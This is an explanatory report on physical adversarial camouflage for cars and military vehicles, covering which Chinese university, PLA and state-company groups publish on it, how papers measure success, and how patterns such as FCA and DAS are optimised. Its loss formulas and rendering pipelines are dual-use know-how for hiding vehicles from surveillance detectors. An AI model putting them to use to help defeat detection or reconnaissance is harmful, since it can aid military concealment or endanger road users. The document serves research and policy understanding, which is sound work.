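# Physical adversarial camouflage against vehicle and aircraft detectors in Chinese research

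## How can paint hide a vehicle from an object detector?

Physical adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern, painted or printed, that makes image-recognition software miss or mislabel the object carrying it. A designer optimises the pattern against a particular piece of software, so it need not resemble anything in nature or match the object's background. Chinese universities, military institutes and defence companies have published work on such patterns for cars, tanks and aircraft.

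An object detector is a neural network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score. Driving systems use detectors to find other road users. Drones and surveillance networks use them to find vehicles in more footage than people could watch, so interest in detectors extends beyond road safety. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) surveys civilian driving research but singles out attacks on vehicle detectors as important to military applications.

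### What a detector puts out

YOLOv3, an older detector that remains a common target in this literature, turns one photograph into thousands of candidate boxes. Each candidate is a short row of numbers, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, write as

b = (b_x, b_y, b_w, b_h, b_obj, b_cls).

The first four numbers give the box's centre, width and height. The next, objectness, is the network's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. The last entry is a list of probabilities, one for each of the 80 everyday classes in COCO, the public photograph collection used to train most of the detectors in these experiments.

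YOLOv3 multiplies a box's objectness by its class probability to get a confidence score, then discards boxes that score below a threshold. If several remaining boxes of the same class overlap heavily, it keeps only the highest-scoring one, a step called non-maximum suppression. The boxes left after this step are the detections.

Suppose a box around a parked car has an objectness of 0.9 and a "car" probability of 0.9. The detector multiplies them to get a score of 0.81, which is above its threshold of 0.25, so it reports the car. If a pattern on the doors and bonnet lowers objectness to 0.25 and changes nothing else, the score falls to 0.225 and the detector discards the box, even though the network still places it correctly and still rates "car" far above "bus" or "boat".

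The pattern has to suppress many candidate boxes, because many cover the same car and the detector reports the car if any one of them scores above the threshold. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) discusses this problem for Faster R-CNN, a detector that works in two stages. One network proposes regions likely to hold an object, then a second names the objects and adjusts the boxes. If a pattern disturbs only some of the proposals, others can take their place. The paper's method therefore attacks the proposal stage first, to leave fewer usable regions, then attacks the naming and the box adjustment as well.

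Papers choose different detection thresholds. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a full-size car in an adversarial pattern and used a threshold of 0.25. Huang and colleagues used 0.5 and give 0.8 as the default for their detector. In one photograph from the wrapped-car test, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.74, which counts as a detection at 0.25 or 0.5 but would be a miss at 0.8. An operator who suspects painted vehicles can lower the threshold, but the detector will then produce more false boxes.

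### Adversarial examples, digital and physical

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier fail by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, give the standard definition: for a network f and an image x, find a small perturbation δ such that

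f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

ε is the maximum size of the change. Under one common measure of size, no pixel may change by more than ε.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of its error. To find δ, the attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Review of physical adversarial attacks against visual deep learning models*). The attacker uses calculus to work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and how steeply. Thousands of tiny changes that each raise the loss together make the network give a wrong answer.

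This is a digital attack, and it requires access to the image between the camera and the network, which someone hiding a parked vehicle rarely has. Peng and colleagues add that sensor noise and natural changes in the scene swamp such faint perturbations.

A physical attack changes the object itself before anyone photographs it. The pattern has to work across different cameras, resolutions, lighting, distances and angles (Wu, 2019), and printing also shifts its colours. Designers therefore don't require the pattern to be faint. Most physical patterns use shapes and colours bold enough for a camera to pick up from several metres away, and people nearby can easily see them.

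An adversarial patch is a printed pattern of limited size, stuck on an object or placed near it. Patches are cheap, and a designer can optimise one by pasting it into flat photographs, but a patch on the bonnet does nothing against a camera behind the car. Adversarial camouflage is applied across the vehicle's surface. Full-coverage camouflage extends over the whole painted body, usually leaving out the glass, tyres and lights so that the vehicle can still be driven. Di and colleagues found that the windows, wheels and headlights of the wrapped car sometimes gave the detector enough evidence to classify it as another kind of vehicle.

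Peng and colleagues distinguish three errors: a lost target, a misidentified target, and a false alarm, where the detector reports an object that does not exist. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, includes an early false-alarm attack using innocuous-looking stickers. Vehicle camouflage aims for the first two errors, but some wrong labels hide a vehicle much better than others. In some images the detector labelled the wrapped car a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase, which would hide it from anyone filtering for vehicles. A car labelled as a truck is hardly hidden, since a driving system would still brake for it and an analyst counting vehicles would still count it. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, 2023), a South Korean method, addressed this by lowering the scores of all valid classes together, so that no label is left above the threshold.

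How the designer makes the pattern also depends on what they know about the detector. In a white-box attack, the designer has the detector's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the designer lacks these and must either submit images to the detector and learn from its outputs, or build the pattern on another detector and hope that the effect carries over. Researchers call this carry-over transfer. Wu considers incomplete knowledge of the target detector usual outside the laboratory.

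A pattern optimised against one detector can be much less effective against another. Huang and colleagues optimised a clothing pattern against one version of Faster R-CNN and tested it on computer-generated figures walking through virtual scenes. The pattern cut that version's recognition rate from 95% to 4%, but cut YOLOv3's only from 100% to 69%. Anyone painting a vehicle to evade an opponent's detector should expect a result closer to the YOLOv3 figure, because they will not have that detector's weights to optimise against.

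### Camouflage for eyes and camouflage for software

Ordinary military camouflage matches the colours of the background and breaks up an object's outline, so that a person fails to distinguish the object from its surroundings. A detector relies on many numerical weights, fitted to labelled photographs, that respond to whatever patterns went with "car" in those photographs. It has no general sense of figure and ground. Adversarial camouflage adds patterns that lower the detector's score for "car" or raise its score for something else, and their colours may be unrelated to the surroundings.

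Huang and colleagues compared optimised patterns with ordinary camouflage on human figures. They rendered the figures standing in 20 virtual scenes, under three levels of light and from 18 camera positions, which gave 1,080 images for each style of dress. Faster R-CNN recognised figures in plain clothes 98% of the time. The rate was 97% for figures in army camouflage clothing with a pilot's cap and snow goggles, and 96% for figures with natural images printed on their clothes. It dropped to 7% for figures with optimised patterns on eight areas of their clothing and accessories.

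The scenes included a bathroom, a living room, a bridge and a market, so the experiment provides little evidence about army fabric in a forest. It does rule out the idea that any busy or irregular pattern will work, since the drop came from the optimisation.

A pattern that keeps a detector from reporting a car can still make the car the most conspicuous thing in a field to a human observer. Hiding the car from both at once is harder than hiding it from either one alone.

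### From CAMOU to the first Chinese work on vehicles

Research on adversarial vehicle camouflage began in the United States. *CAMOU* (Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues, 2019), released in 2018, was the first physical camouflage for vehicles, according to the 2025 driving review. One of its four authors, Philip David, was at the US Army Research Laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues could paint a virtual car in a simulator, photograph it and have a detector score the picture, but the simulator supplied no gradients, so they could not calculate how changing one spot of colour would change the score. They therefore trained a second network to imitate the whole process and predict the detector's score from a camouflage pattern and a scene. They alternated between improving this network and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. The finished pattern repeated across the car body. They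 reported that it hid vehicles in many test cases and also worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors, but they tested it only in the simulator.

Wang and colleagues later ran a small test of CAMOU outside simulation, to compare it with their own method. They printed the CAMOU pattern, stuck it on a toy car and photographed the car from eight directions. The pattern reduced detection, but by very different amounts for the two detectors tested. YOLOv5, a successor to YOLOv3, found the car in 72% of the photographs, down from 100% without the pattern, while Faster R-CNN's detection rate fell from 89% to 44%.

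Researchers at the Army laboratory have continued to work in the field, co-writing *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), which uses an image-editing model to redraw the vehicle in a photograph. One of its two modes makes the vehicle resemble its immediate surroundings, reintroducing the background matching that the technique had abandoned.

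Chinese researchers studied physical attacks on detectors in general before they turned to vehicles. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, a group mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published *Seeing isn't Believing* on the subject in December 2018. The earliest Chinese experiment on cars appears to be in a 2019 paper by Huang and colleagues, whose lead author was at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. That paper mostly concerns people and covers cars near the end, to check that the method extends to rigid objects.

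For that check they used two real cars, a Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, and kept the pattern off the windows, lights and tyres. The detector recognised the bare cars every time, but with the pattern on it labelled the vehicle correctly in only 29 of 120 photographs (24%) and 120 of 453 video frames (26%). These are strong results for real cars, but the photographs were taken from 8 to 12 metres away and within a 90-degree arc, so they don't show how well the pattern works at longer range or from the other sides.

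In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020), a Tsinghua University group supported by Toyota tried to rebuild CAMOU's clone network but could not get it to work, so they used a method without gradients. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that most later papers in the field also use. They enlarged a small mosaic of coloured blocks, repeated it over the car, and searched for combinations of block colours that lowered the detector's score. The method needs only the detector's outputs, so it is a black-box attack in the strict sense.

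### Counting hits and misses

Papers in this field report results in several measures, and sometimes use the same name for different calculations. An invented test illustrates the differences. A car appears once in each of 100 photographs, and the detector finds it in 95 when it is unpainted. After the researchers paint the car and repeat the photographs, the detector finds it in 60, all among the original 95. In the painted set, the detector also draws three false boxes, labelling other things as "car".

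| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, unpainted | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Miss rate, painted | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Attack success rate | 35 / 95 | 37% |
| P@0.5 as the share of cars found (Wang and colleagues) | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| P@0.5 as precision (Di and colleagues) | 60 / 63 | 95% |

The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector fails to find. The attack success rate leaves out the five photographs in which the detector missed the car even without the paint, and measures the share of the other 95 in which the paint made the detector fail. It usually counts a mislabelled car, such as one identified as a truck, as a success along with a car that isn't detected at all.

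P@0.5 is the most confusing label because papers use it for different measures. *FCA* uses it for the percentage of cars that the detector finds correctly, where a box is correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of their combined area. Di and colleagues use it for precision, TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of correct boxes and FP the number of false ones. That formula doesn't include missed cars, so a detector that found the painted car in only one of 100 photographs and drew no false boxes would score 100%. The 60% and the 95% describe the same photographs, but anyone comparing them would conclude that one paint job had worked far better than the other.

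The "0.5" also means different things in different papers. Huang and colleagues ignore box overlap and apply a confidence threshold of 0.5, because they care only whether the detector classifies the object correctly. Their p0.5 is the share of cases in which it does so both with and without the pattern. The Tsinghua report also treats a car as missed when its best score falls below 0.5, and divides the number of images with a detection by the total number of images. In the invented test, both calculations would give 60%, the same as *FCA*, but only if every box that clears the confidence threshold is also in the right place.

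Peng and colleagues define attack success differently, as one minus the ratio of recall under attack to recall without it, where recall is the share of real objects found. Here that is 1 − 0.60/0.95, or 37%, the same as the photograph-by-photograph count. The two measures agree because the detector also found the unpainted car in all 60 photographs where it found the painted one. If it had missed the unpainted car in four of those 60, only 56 of the 95 original detections would have remained after painting. The photograph-by-photograph count would then have risen to 39 out of 95, or 41%, while the recall version stayed at 37%.

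Several papers also give average precision (AP), which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds; AP50 applies the half-overlap rule. AP depends on how the boxes rank by score. If paint lowers every car's score from 0.90 to 0.74 and all the false boxes score lower than that, AP does not change, even though an operator using a threshold of 0.8 would miss every car.

None of these measures separates the effect of optimisation from the effect of an unusual paint job. To do that, researchers also need to test the same vehicle in an equally bold but unoptimised pattern. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison by dressing their virtual figures in clothing patterned with natural images.

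## Who in China does this research?

Researchers at Sun Yat-sen and Tsinghua universities ran the first Chinese experiments on cars. Since 2021, research institutes and colleges of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have published regularly on the subject, and state-owned defence companies have joined them. The affiliations, email addresses and grant numbers on these papers show who works with whom.

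### Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University

Researchers at Beihang University in Beijing developed DAS (Dual Attention Suppression), a camouflage method that several later groups use for comparison. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) lists six authors, including Wang Jiakai, Liu Aishan and Liu Xianglong, and one address, the university's State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment. The researchers released their code. They said a lack of funds had limited them to a toy car and patterns from an office laser printer, and they left a test on a real vehicle for future work.

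Those three and another of the original authors later published a successor to DAS, *Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Besides Beihang, its listed affiliations are Henan University of Science and Technology and Zhongguancun Laboratory, a state laboratory in Beijing. Its experiments cover classifiers, which name the object in a picture without locating it.

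Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an approach the subject from control engineering. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) comes from the university's School of Automation, with a co-author at a Beijing laboratory for complex-system control. The paper lists adversarial attack and defence among one author's main interests.

Both universities teach civilian students, but they also belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology with long-standing ties to weapons research. Harbin Institute of Technology, whose Shenzhen campus publishes many papers on car camouflage, is another member.

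### Military institutes and colleges

FCA, the full-coverage method of Wang and colleagues, has eight authors. Seven work at the Defense Innovation Institute in Beijing, part of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research organisation. The eighth, Wang Donghua, was at Zhejiang University, a civilian university in Hangzhou. Three of the seven gave email addresses at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university in Changsha, Hunan province. The paper also acknowledges a Hunan grant for postgraduate research, which is a second sign of the NUDT connection because neither institution on the title page is in Hunan.

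Five of the eight researchers who worked on FCA soon published *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022), which describes a pattern meant to fool both human observers and detectors. Wang Donghua and Yao Wen, who worked on both papers, also led the 2022 survey of physical attacks that supplied the previous section's definition of an adversarial example. The institute evidently has a team working on the subject.

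NUDT has its own vehicle method, ASA (Attack on Separable Attention), published in *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2022). Six of the paper's eight authors are at NUDT, one is at the Defense Innovation Institute and one is at Anhui University of Technology. They photographed a virtual car in CARLA from 10 to 50 metres away, with the camera pitched at 50, 70 or 90 degrees. Those steep views suit a drone better than another car on the road, but the researchers mention no military use in the introduction. Beihang's images also include a 90-degree view, but from no farther than 20 metres.

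ASA's corresponding author is Zhong Ping, a name that also appears on an earlier NUDT paper, *地/空背景下红外图像弱小飞机目标检测跟踪数据集*. In it, Hui, Song and colleagues (2020) released 16,177 infrared frames of small fixed-wing drones for testing software that finds and tracks aircraft, and listed long-range precision strike among the applications. The work came from NUDT's automatic target recognition laboratory and an institute of China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a missile maker. The dataset is for finding aircraft, the opposite problem to ASA's, but a laboratory that builds detectors is a natural place to study how they fail.

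Army colleges form another cluster. *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors*, a 2022 conference paper by Duan, Chen and colleagues, lists the Army Military Transportation University in Zhenjiang, the Army Engineering University in Nanjing, a railway college at Hunan University of Technology, and a research institute of the state electronics company CETC. Author biographies in a follow-up, *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2024), suggest that much of this collaboration consists of the Army Engineering University and its former doctoral students. Duan Yexin received a doctorate there in 2021 and now lectures at the Army Military Transportation University. He Zhengyun received a doctorate from the Army Engineering University in 2023 and lectures at Hunan University of Technology. Pan Zhisong, a professor at the Army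 Engineering University, is the corresponding author of both papers.

The follow-up paper describes attacks on classifiers, including a black-box attack on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. In 42% of attempts, Clarifai returned the wrong label that the researchers had chosen.

The wrapped-car test of 2026 came from the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology. Di and colleagues list the institute's postcode as 710025 and name no parent organisation. The Rocket Force University of Engineering, which trains officers for the PLA service that operates China's land-based missiles, uses the same postcode. This makes a link to the Rocket Force plausible, but a postcode can cover many unrelated buildings and the paper doesn't establish a link.

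### State companies

CETC (China Electronics Technology Group Corporation) makes radar and other military electronics. The institute that worked with the army colleges belongs to CETC, as does the Information Science Academy in Beijing, which compared DAS, FCA and ASA in simulated traffic. In *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present this comparison as research on the safety of automated driving. They report no external funding, which suggests that their employers paid for the work. They offer the data only on request, saying they plan further research.

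The China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology (CALT) builds Long March space rockets and ballistic missiles. Five engineers at its research and development centre wrote *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Missiles and Space Vehicles*. The paper presents patches as a way to protect valuable equipment from automated reconnaissance.

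### Civilian work and its funding

The most productive civilian group is at Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus. Its members wrote *RAUCA* (2024), its successor *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), and *CNCA* (2024), which generates patterns from a written description such as "colorful camouflage". Zhou, a member of the group, also released its simulator images in *Multi-weather vehicle dataset for camouflage generation* (2024). The images cover 16 combinations of sun height and fog.

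*RAUCA* acknowledges in its impact statement that attackers could use the method against automated driving. It recommends training detectors on its patterns and testing them against those patterns before deployment. Funding came from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a national research and development programme, a Guangdong provincial laboratory, seven Shenzhen city grants, the authors' own university and the Fok Ying Tung Education Foundation.

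The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, also paid for FCA and for both army-college papers. Duan and colleagues used the same grant, number 62076251, in 2022 and 2024. A foundation grant therefore can't be used to tell civilian from military work, but it is a sign of academic research more than of weapons procurement.

Civilian researchers have gone further than most of the military authors in putting patterns on real vehicles. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), from Tsinghua University, describes aluminium stickers that hid two real Mercedes-Benz cars from a detector working on infrared images.

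### Shared people, images and scores

Several researchers connect the groups. Gong Zhiqiang of the Defense Innovation Institute co-wrote both FCA and ASA. Zhang Tianyuan, joint first author of the CETC comparison, lists affiliations with both CETC and Beihang.

Groups that haven't written papers together still use each other's data and code. FCA came from a team with no earlier joint paper with Beihang, but it used Beihang's published CARLA images unchanged, 12,500 for training and 3,000 for testing. Because the test images and detectors were the same, FCA also copied Beihang's scores for earlier methods instead of running those methods again. One score differs, probably because of a copying error. Beihang's paper gives DAS a P@0.5 of 65.81% against SSD, another common detector, while FCA's table gives 68.81%.

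The toy-car tests are harder to compare. FCA followed Beihang's procedure with a different printer and phone, and both tests included CAMOU. YOLOv5 scored 99% on the CAMOU car in Beihang's test and 72% in FCA's. This 27-point gap for the same method and detector is larger than many of the differences papers report between methods.

Each group also tends to rank its own method first. FCA beat DAS in the FCA paper, and ASA beat both in the NUDT paper. In the Shenzhen group's comparison for *CNCA*, DAS beat only ordinary car paint, and FCA did only slightly better than a random pattern. Jiang and colleagues had no method to promote, which makes their comparison more useful, although two of the six authors have Beihang addresses.

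### The "Huiyan Action" contest

NUDT and the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, organise "Huiyan Action" (*huiyan* means roughly "discerning eyes"), a national contest in which algorithms compete against each other. Yang and colleagues used the contest's images for their patch experiments. The collection has 26,200 training images and 1,200 test images in 20 classes, including main battle tanks, howitzers, helicopters, early-warning aircraft and amphibious assault ships.

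Research on recognising military equipment requires labelled pictures of it, but the COCO photograph collection has classes for cars and aeroplanes and none for tanks or howitzers. The contest supplied such pictures to engineers at a missile company. Yang and colleagues then added pictures of civilian cars from a public American collection, because they wanted the classifier to mistake the military equipment for cars.

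They describe the contest's images but not its rules, dates or entrants, so it is unclear from their paper whether contestants designed patterns, defended classifiers against them, or did both. The society behind the contest also hosts the National Wargame Simulation Competition, which attracts students. Beijing University of Chemical Technology, whose own students enter, describes it as a public-interest event for national defence education.

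PLA bodies run many technology contests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined public announcements of these contests and found that over half of the challenges concerned drones and defence against them. Other subjects included cybersecurity and AI. The hosts included NUDT and an institute of the Academy of Military Sciences. CSET interprets the mix of hosts as a sign that the PLA looks to both civilian and military institutions for new technology. The Diplomat's *The PLA's AI Competitions* (2020) describes an earlier example, the Rocket Force's "Intelligent Rocket and Fire Eyes" challenge, which sought AI methods for precision strike and had support from a CASIC institute that works on missile guidance.

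### How much an affiliation can show

A military address on a paper shows that someone at a military institution worked on the problem and that the institution allowed publication. Repeated papers by the same people, as at the Defense Innovation Institute, show lasting interest. Neither shows that the PLA has painted any vehicle this way. FCA tested a toy car and the army colleges tested a 3D-printed model, neither of which is close to equipment a unit could use. But an organisation with a working product would have good reason to keep it secret, so the open literature can't rule one out.

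Affiliation is also an unreliable guide to purpose. The army colleges wanted detectors to mistake a jeep for a person or a stop sign because such errors would be dangerous in traffic. That goal does not fit an attempt to hide a jeep. FCA attacks the "car" class because vehicle surveillance is common in daily life. By contrast, *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022), from the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, discusses using adversarial examples to slow an opponent's "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. A paper's stated purpose is better evidence of its aim than affiliation is, but it isn't conclusive, since researchers may pick a civilian example simply because public images and simulators contain cars.

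Researchers outside China also do this work, sometimes with military involvement. CAMOU had a US Army co-author, and *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024), also American, describes ways to hide vehicles from detectors in remote-sensing images. Suryanto's *ACTIVE* is South Korean, and researchers at the University of Adelaide in Australia have tested patterns on cars seen from above. Norwegian defence researchers have studied patterns for warships, and a Dutch group has studied patches for military aircraft. Yang and colleagues cite the Norwegian and Dutch papers as examples of hiding valuable ships and aircraft from reconnaissance drones.

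## How is a pattern for a whole vehicle computed?

Most Chinese groups now compute vehicle camouflage with a program that repeats the same steps thousands of times. It paints a virtual car, places it in a simulated street, runs a detector on the resulting image, and adjusts the paint to make the detector perform slightly worse in the next round. The groups differ mainly in how they define worse performance.

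### From the paint to the detector and back

The virtual car consists of a mesh and a texture. The mesh is a shell of small triangles that fixes the car's shape, and the texture is a flat image that wraps around the mesh to colour it. The optimisation changes only the colours of the texture.

For FCA, Wang and colleagues at the Defense Innovation Institute start with a texture of random noise. At each step, the program takes a batch of CARLA pictures, each showing a car in a street and stored with the camera's position. For each picture, a renderer (software that turns a 3D model into an image) draws the textured car from the same position on an empty background.

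The drawn car then has to replace the one in the picture. A separate network traces the outline of the original car and produces a mask m, a grid with 1 for every pixel on the car and 0 for every other pixel. If O is the drawn car and I is the CARLA picture, the composite is

I_adv = m · O + (1 − m) · I.

The renderer supplies the pixels on the car, and CARLA supplies the rest. DAS, the earlier Beihang method, added the pattern's pixel values to those of the original car. Wang and colleagues replaced that step because it made the optimisation converge slowly.

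The detector processes the composite, and a loss function turns its output into a single number. Camouflage papers usually define and minimise a separate loss that falls as the detector does worse, whereas digital attacks raise the detector's training loss.

The program next works backwards through the calculation to find how each point in the texture affects the loss. Suppose one pixel of the composite takes 60% of its red value from one texture point and 40% from a neighbouring point, and that raising the pixel's red value by one unit would raise the loss by 0.002. Raising the first point's red value by one unit would then raise the loss by 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0012 through that pixel. The program adds up these effects over every pixel the point influences, in every picture of the batch, and shifts the point's colour slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats the process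 with a new batch.

### Why the renderer has to be differentiable

Working backwards requires a derivative at every stage. Detectors provide derivatives because they are trained with them, but CARLA runs on a game engine that does not. Zhang and colleagues got around this by training an imitation network for CAMOU, and the Tsinghua group did so by searching through coloured blocks. *R-PGA* (2026), a camouflage method, describes both as early explorations that came before differentiable rendering. Later groups kept CARLA for the street scenes and drew the car with a second renderer that provides derivatives.

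*Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) presents the kind of renderer that FCA uses. An ordinary renderer colours a pixel by checking which triangle covers the pixel's centre. Moving a corner of that triangle slightly usually changes nothing, but moving it a little further makes the pixel's colour jump. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an optimiser can't use it to work out which way to move the corner. Kato and colleagues' renderer produces the same images but treats the jump as a gradual slope when calculating derivatives.

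That solves a problem with changing shapes, but camouflage changes only colours. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that when the object and camera stay still, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant. They write the whole image as Mx + b, where x is the texture, M holds the weights and b is the background. They modified a standard renderer to output the weights, then took the derivative of that formula. So a camouflage designer mostly needs a renderer that gives access to these weights. Abrupt changes at edges can still disrupt the gradient, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, smooth them out at outlines, at texture seams and where one part of the car hides another.

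The early differentiable renderers had very simple lighting. In Kato and colleagues' renderer, a surface's brightness depends only on an even background light and a single light from one direction. It omits effects such as the sky reflected in a bonnet or a tree's shadow across a door, so the rendered car can look out of place in a detailed CARLA street. Later renderers model weather and reflections.

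### Making one pattern work in many photographs

A texture optimised on a single picture would probably fail as soon as the camera moved. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this through expectation over transformation, which optimises the average result over many random viewing conditions. In the form used for camouflage, the aim is to find the texture x that minimises

E_{t∼T} [ L( f( t(x) ) ) ].

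Here t is one way of turning the texture into a picture, with a particular angle, distance and light. T is the range of conditions the designer chooses, f is the network, L is the loss, and E means the average. The program can't calculate the average over every possible view, so it estimates it from a fresh sample at each step. To save computing time, Athalye and colleagues reused some of their 40 views, replacing at least eight at each step.

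Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle, adding camera noise, changes of light and printing errors to the simulated conditions. An image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle, the label they had chosen, in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, and a turtle in two. The method worked less well on a printed baseball, which the classifier called an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. The results show that the averaging works, but they are weak evidence about cars, because the objects were small and the network did not have to locate them. The researchers also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger, more visible change to the surface.

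The FCA training set has the same function. Its 12,500 images show the car from different angles and distances, and a single texture has to lower the loss across all of them.

A pattern that works well on average can still fail from some views. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that different angles often call for opposite changes to the same part of the texture, which partly cancel out when the program adds them together. A car far from the camera also covers few pixels, so each picture of it updates only scattered points in the texture. Their method first deals with the views in which the attack is doing worst, removes the overlap between updates from different views, and copies each update to nearby points that received none.

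Designers also add terms that have nothing to do with the detector. A smoothness loss penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. FCA uses

L_smooth = Σ [ (x_{i,j} − x_{i+1,j})² + (x_{i,j} − x_{i,j+1})² ],

where x_{i,j} is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. Because the formula squares each difference, sharp edges cost more than gradual ones. One jump from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.36, while two steps of 0.3 add only 0.18. Cameras rarely capture extreme contrasts between adjacent pixels, so a pattern that depends on fine speckle would lose its effect in a photograph. Smoother patterns also look less odd to people.

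A printability score deals with colours that a screen can show but a printer cannot reproduce. The designer prints a palette, photographs it and makes a list P of the colours that came out. The score for a colour c is the product of its distances from every colour on the list:

NPS(c) = ∏_{p∈P} |c − p|.

This term is zero when c matches a printable colour and grows as c moves away from all of them. FCA has no such term, and neither does triplet attention suppression, Beihang's successor to DAS. Both groups printed their patterns, so colour errors may partly explain why the patterns worked less well outside the simulator.

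### DAS and triplet attention suppression

The Beihang researchers designed DAS around the idea that different networks rely on similar parts of a picture. If so, a pattern that disturbs those parts on one network should also work on networks the designer has never had access to.

They call these parts the network's "attention". For a chosen class, such as "car", a program measures how much each area of the picture contributes to the class score and draws the result as a heat map. The evidence that different networks produce similar maps is rather thin. Wang and colleagues at Beihang reported similar maps for six classifiers in their 2024 paper on triplet attention suppression, but they compared them mainly on a picture of a panda.

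DAS breaks up the hot areas on the heat map. The program marks every pixel above a threshold and groups touching pixels into regions. The loss is

L_d = (1/K) Σ_k G_k / (N − N_k),

where K is the number of regions, G_k is the total heat in region k, N_k is the number of pixels in that region and N is the number of pixels in the whole map. Take a map of 100 pixels with one hot region of 40 pixels, each with a value of 0.9. The region's heat is 36, and 36/60 gives a loss of 0.6. If the pattern leaves two separate regions of 10 pixels at 0.6, each has a heat of 6, and the loss falls to 6/90, or about 0.07.

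DAS also tries to make the pattern look like something a person might put on a car. The designers begin with a familiar picture, in their experiments a smiling face, and penalise changes to it:

L_e = ‖ (β·E + 1) ⊙ (T_adv − T_0) ‖².

T_0 is the texture with the original picture, T_adv is the altered texture, and ⊙ means point-by-point multiplication. E is 1 on the picture's edges and 0 elsewhere. With β set at 8, the formula multiplies a change on an edge by nine before squaring it, so the change counts 81 times as much as the same change elsewhere. The optimiser therefore mostly preserves the outline of the face and makes most of its changes away from the edges.

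The 2024 method adds a third component. The researchers ask the classifier what the original picture shows, call that class c, and reward the pattern for concentrating the heat map for c on the painted part of the car:

L_l = log(heat for c outside the painted area) − log(heat for c inside it).

They name this lateral inhibition, after the way active nerve cells can suppress their neighbours. The complete objective is to minimise

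L_d + L_l + λ(L_e + L_s),

where L_s is a smoothness loss and λ sets how much appearance counts. The paper gives λ as 10⁻⁴ in one place and 10⁻⁵ in another. A larger λ makes the pattern look more natural and weakens the attack. DAS is essentially this objective without L_l.

The researchers optimised the pattern on one classifier and tested it on six others, using 3,000 CARLA images. On average, the six recognised the plain car in 64% of the images. DAS lowered this to 42% and triplet attention suppression to 37%. Most of the drop came from the optimisation, since the smiling face alone lowered recognition only to 62% and an ordinary camouflage texture to 58%.

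The new method also leads DAS only slightly in average attack success rate, at 47.6% against 46.1%. Lateral inhibition, which draws the network towards a wrong answer, lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points on its own. The original attention-scattering loss, which breaks up the network's evidence for the right answer, lowered it by 22.7. Using both lowered it by 27.2, only 1.5 points more than lateral inhibition alone.

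They also stuck printed patterns on a toy car and took 96 photographs of each. The six classifiers recognised the plain toy 58% of the time, the DAS version 40% and the newer version 33%. They report that the pattern misled a Hikvision surveillance camera they had bought, but give only example pictures and no counts. In simulation, the pattern was less effective against more recent kinds of network, succeeding 29.5% of the time against vision transformers and 17.1% against models that combine vision and language.

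### FCA's objective and results

FCA targets the detector's output directly. Wang and colleagues optimised it on YOLOv3, with a loss made of three terms:

L_adv = α·L_iou + β·L_obj + γ·L_cls.

L_iou is the overlap between the predicted box and the true box, added up over the three image scales at which YOLOv3 searches for objects. L_obj is the objectness value and L_cls is the probability of "car". Minimising all three pushes the box off the car, lowers the network's estimate that any object is present, and lowers its estimate that the object is a car. The complete objective adds the smoothness loss:

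L_total = L_adv + μ·L_smooth.

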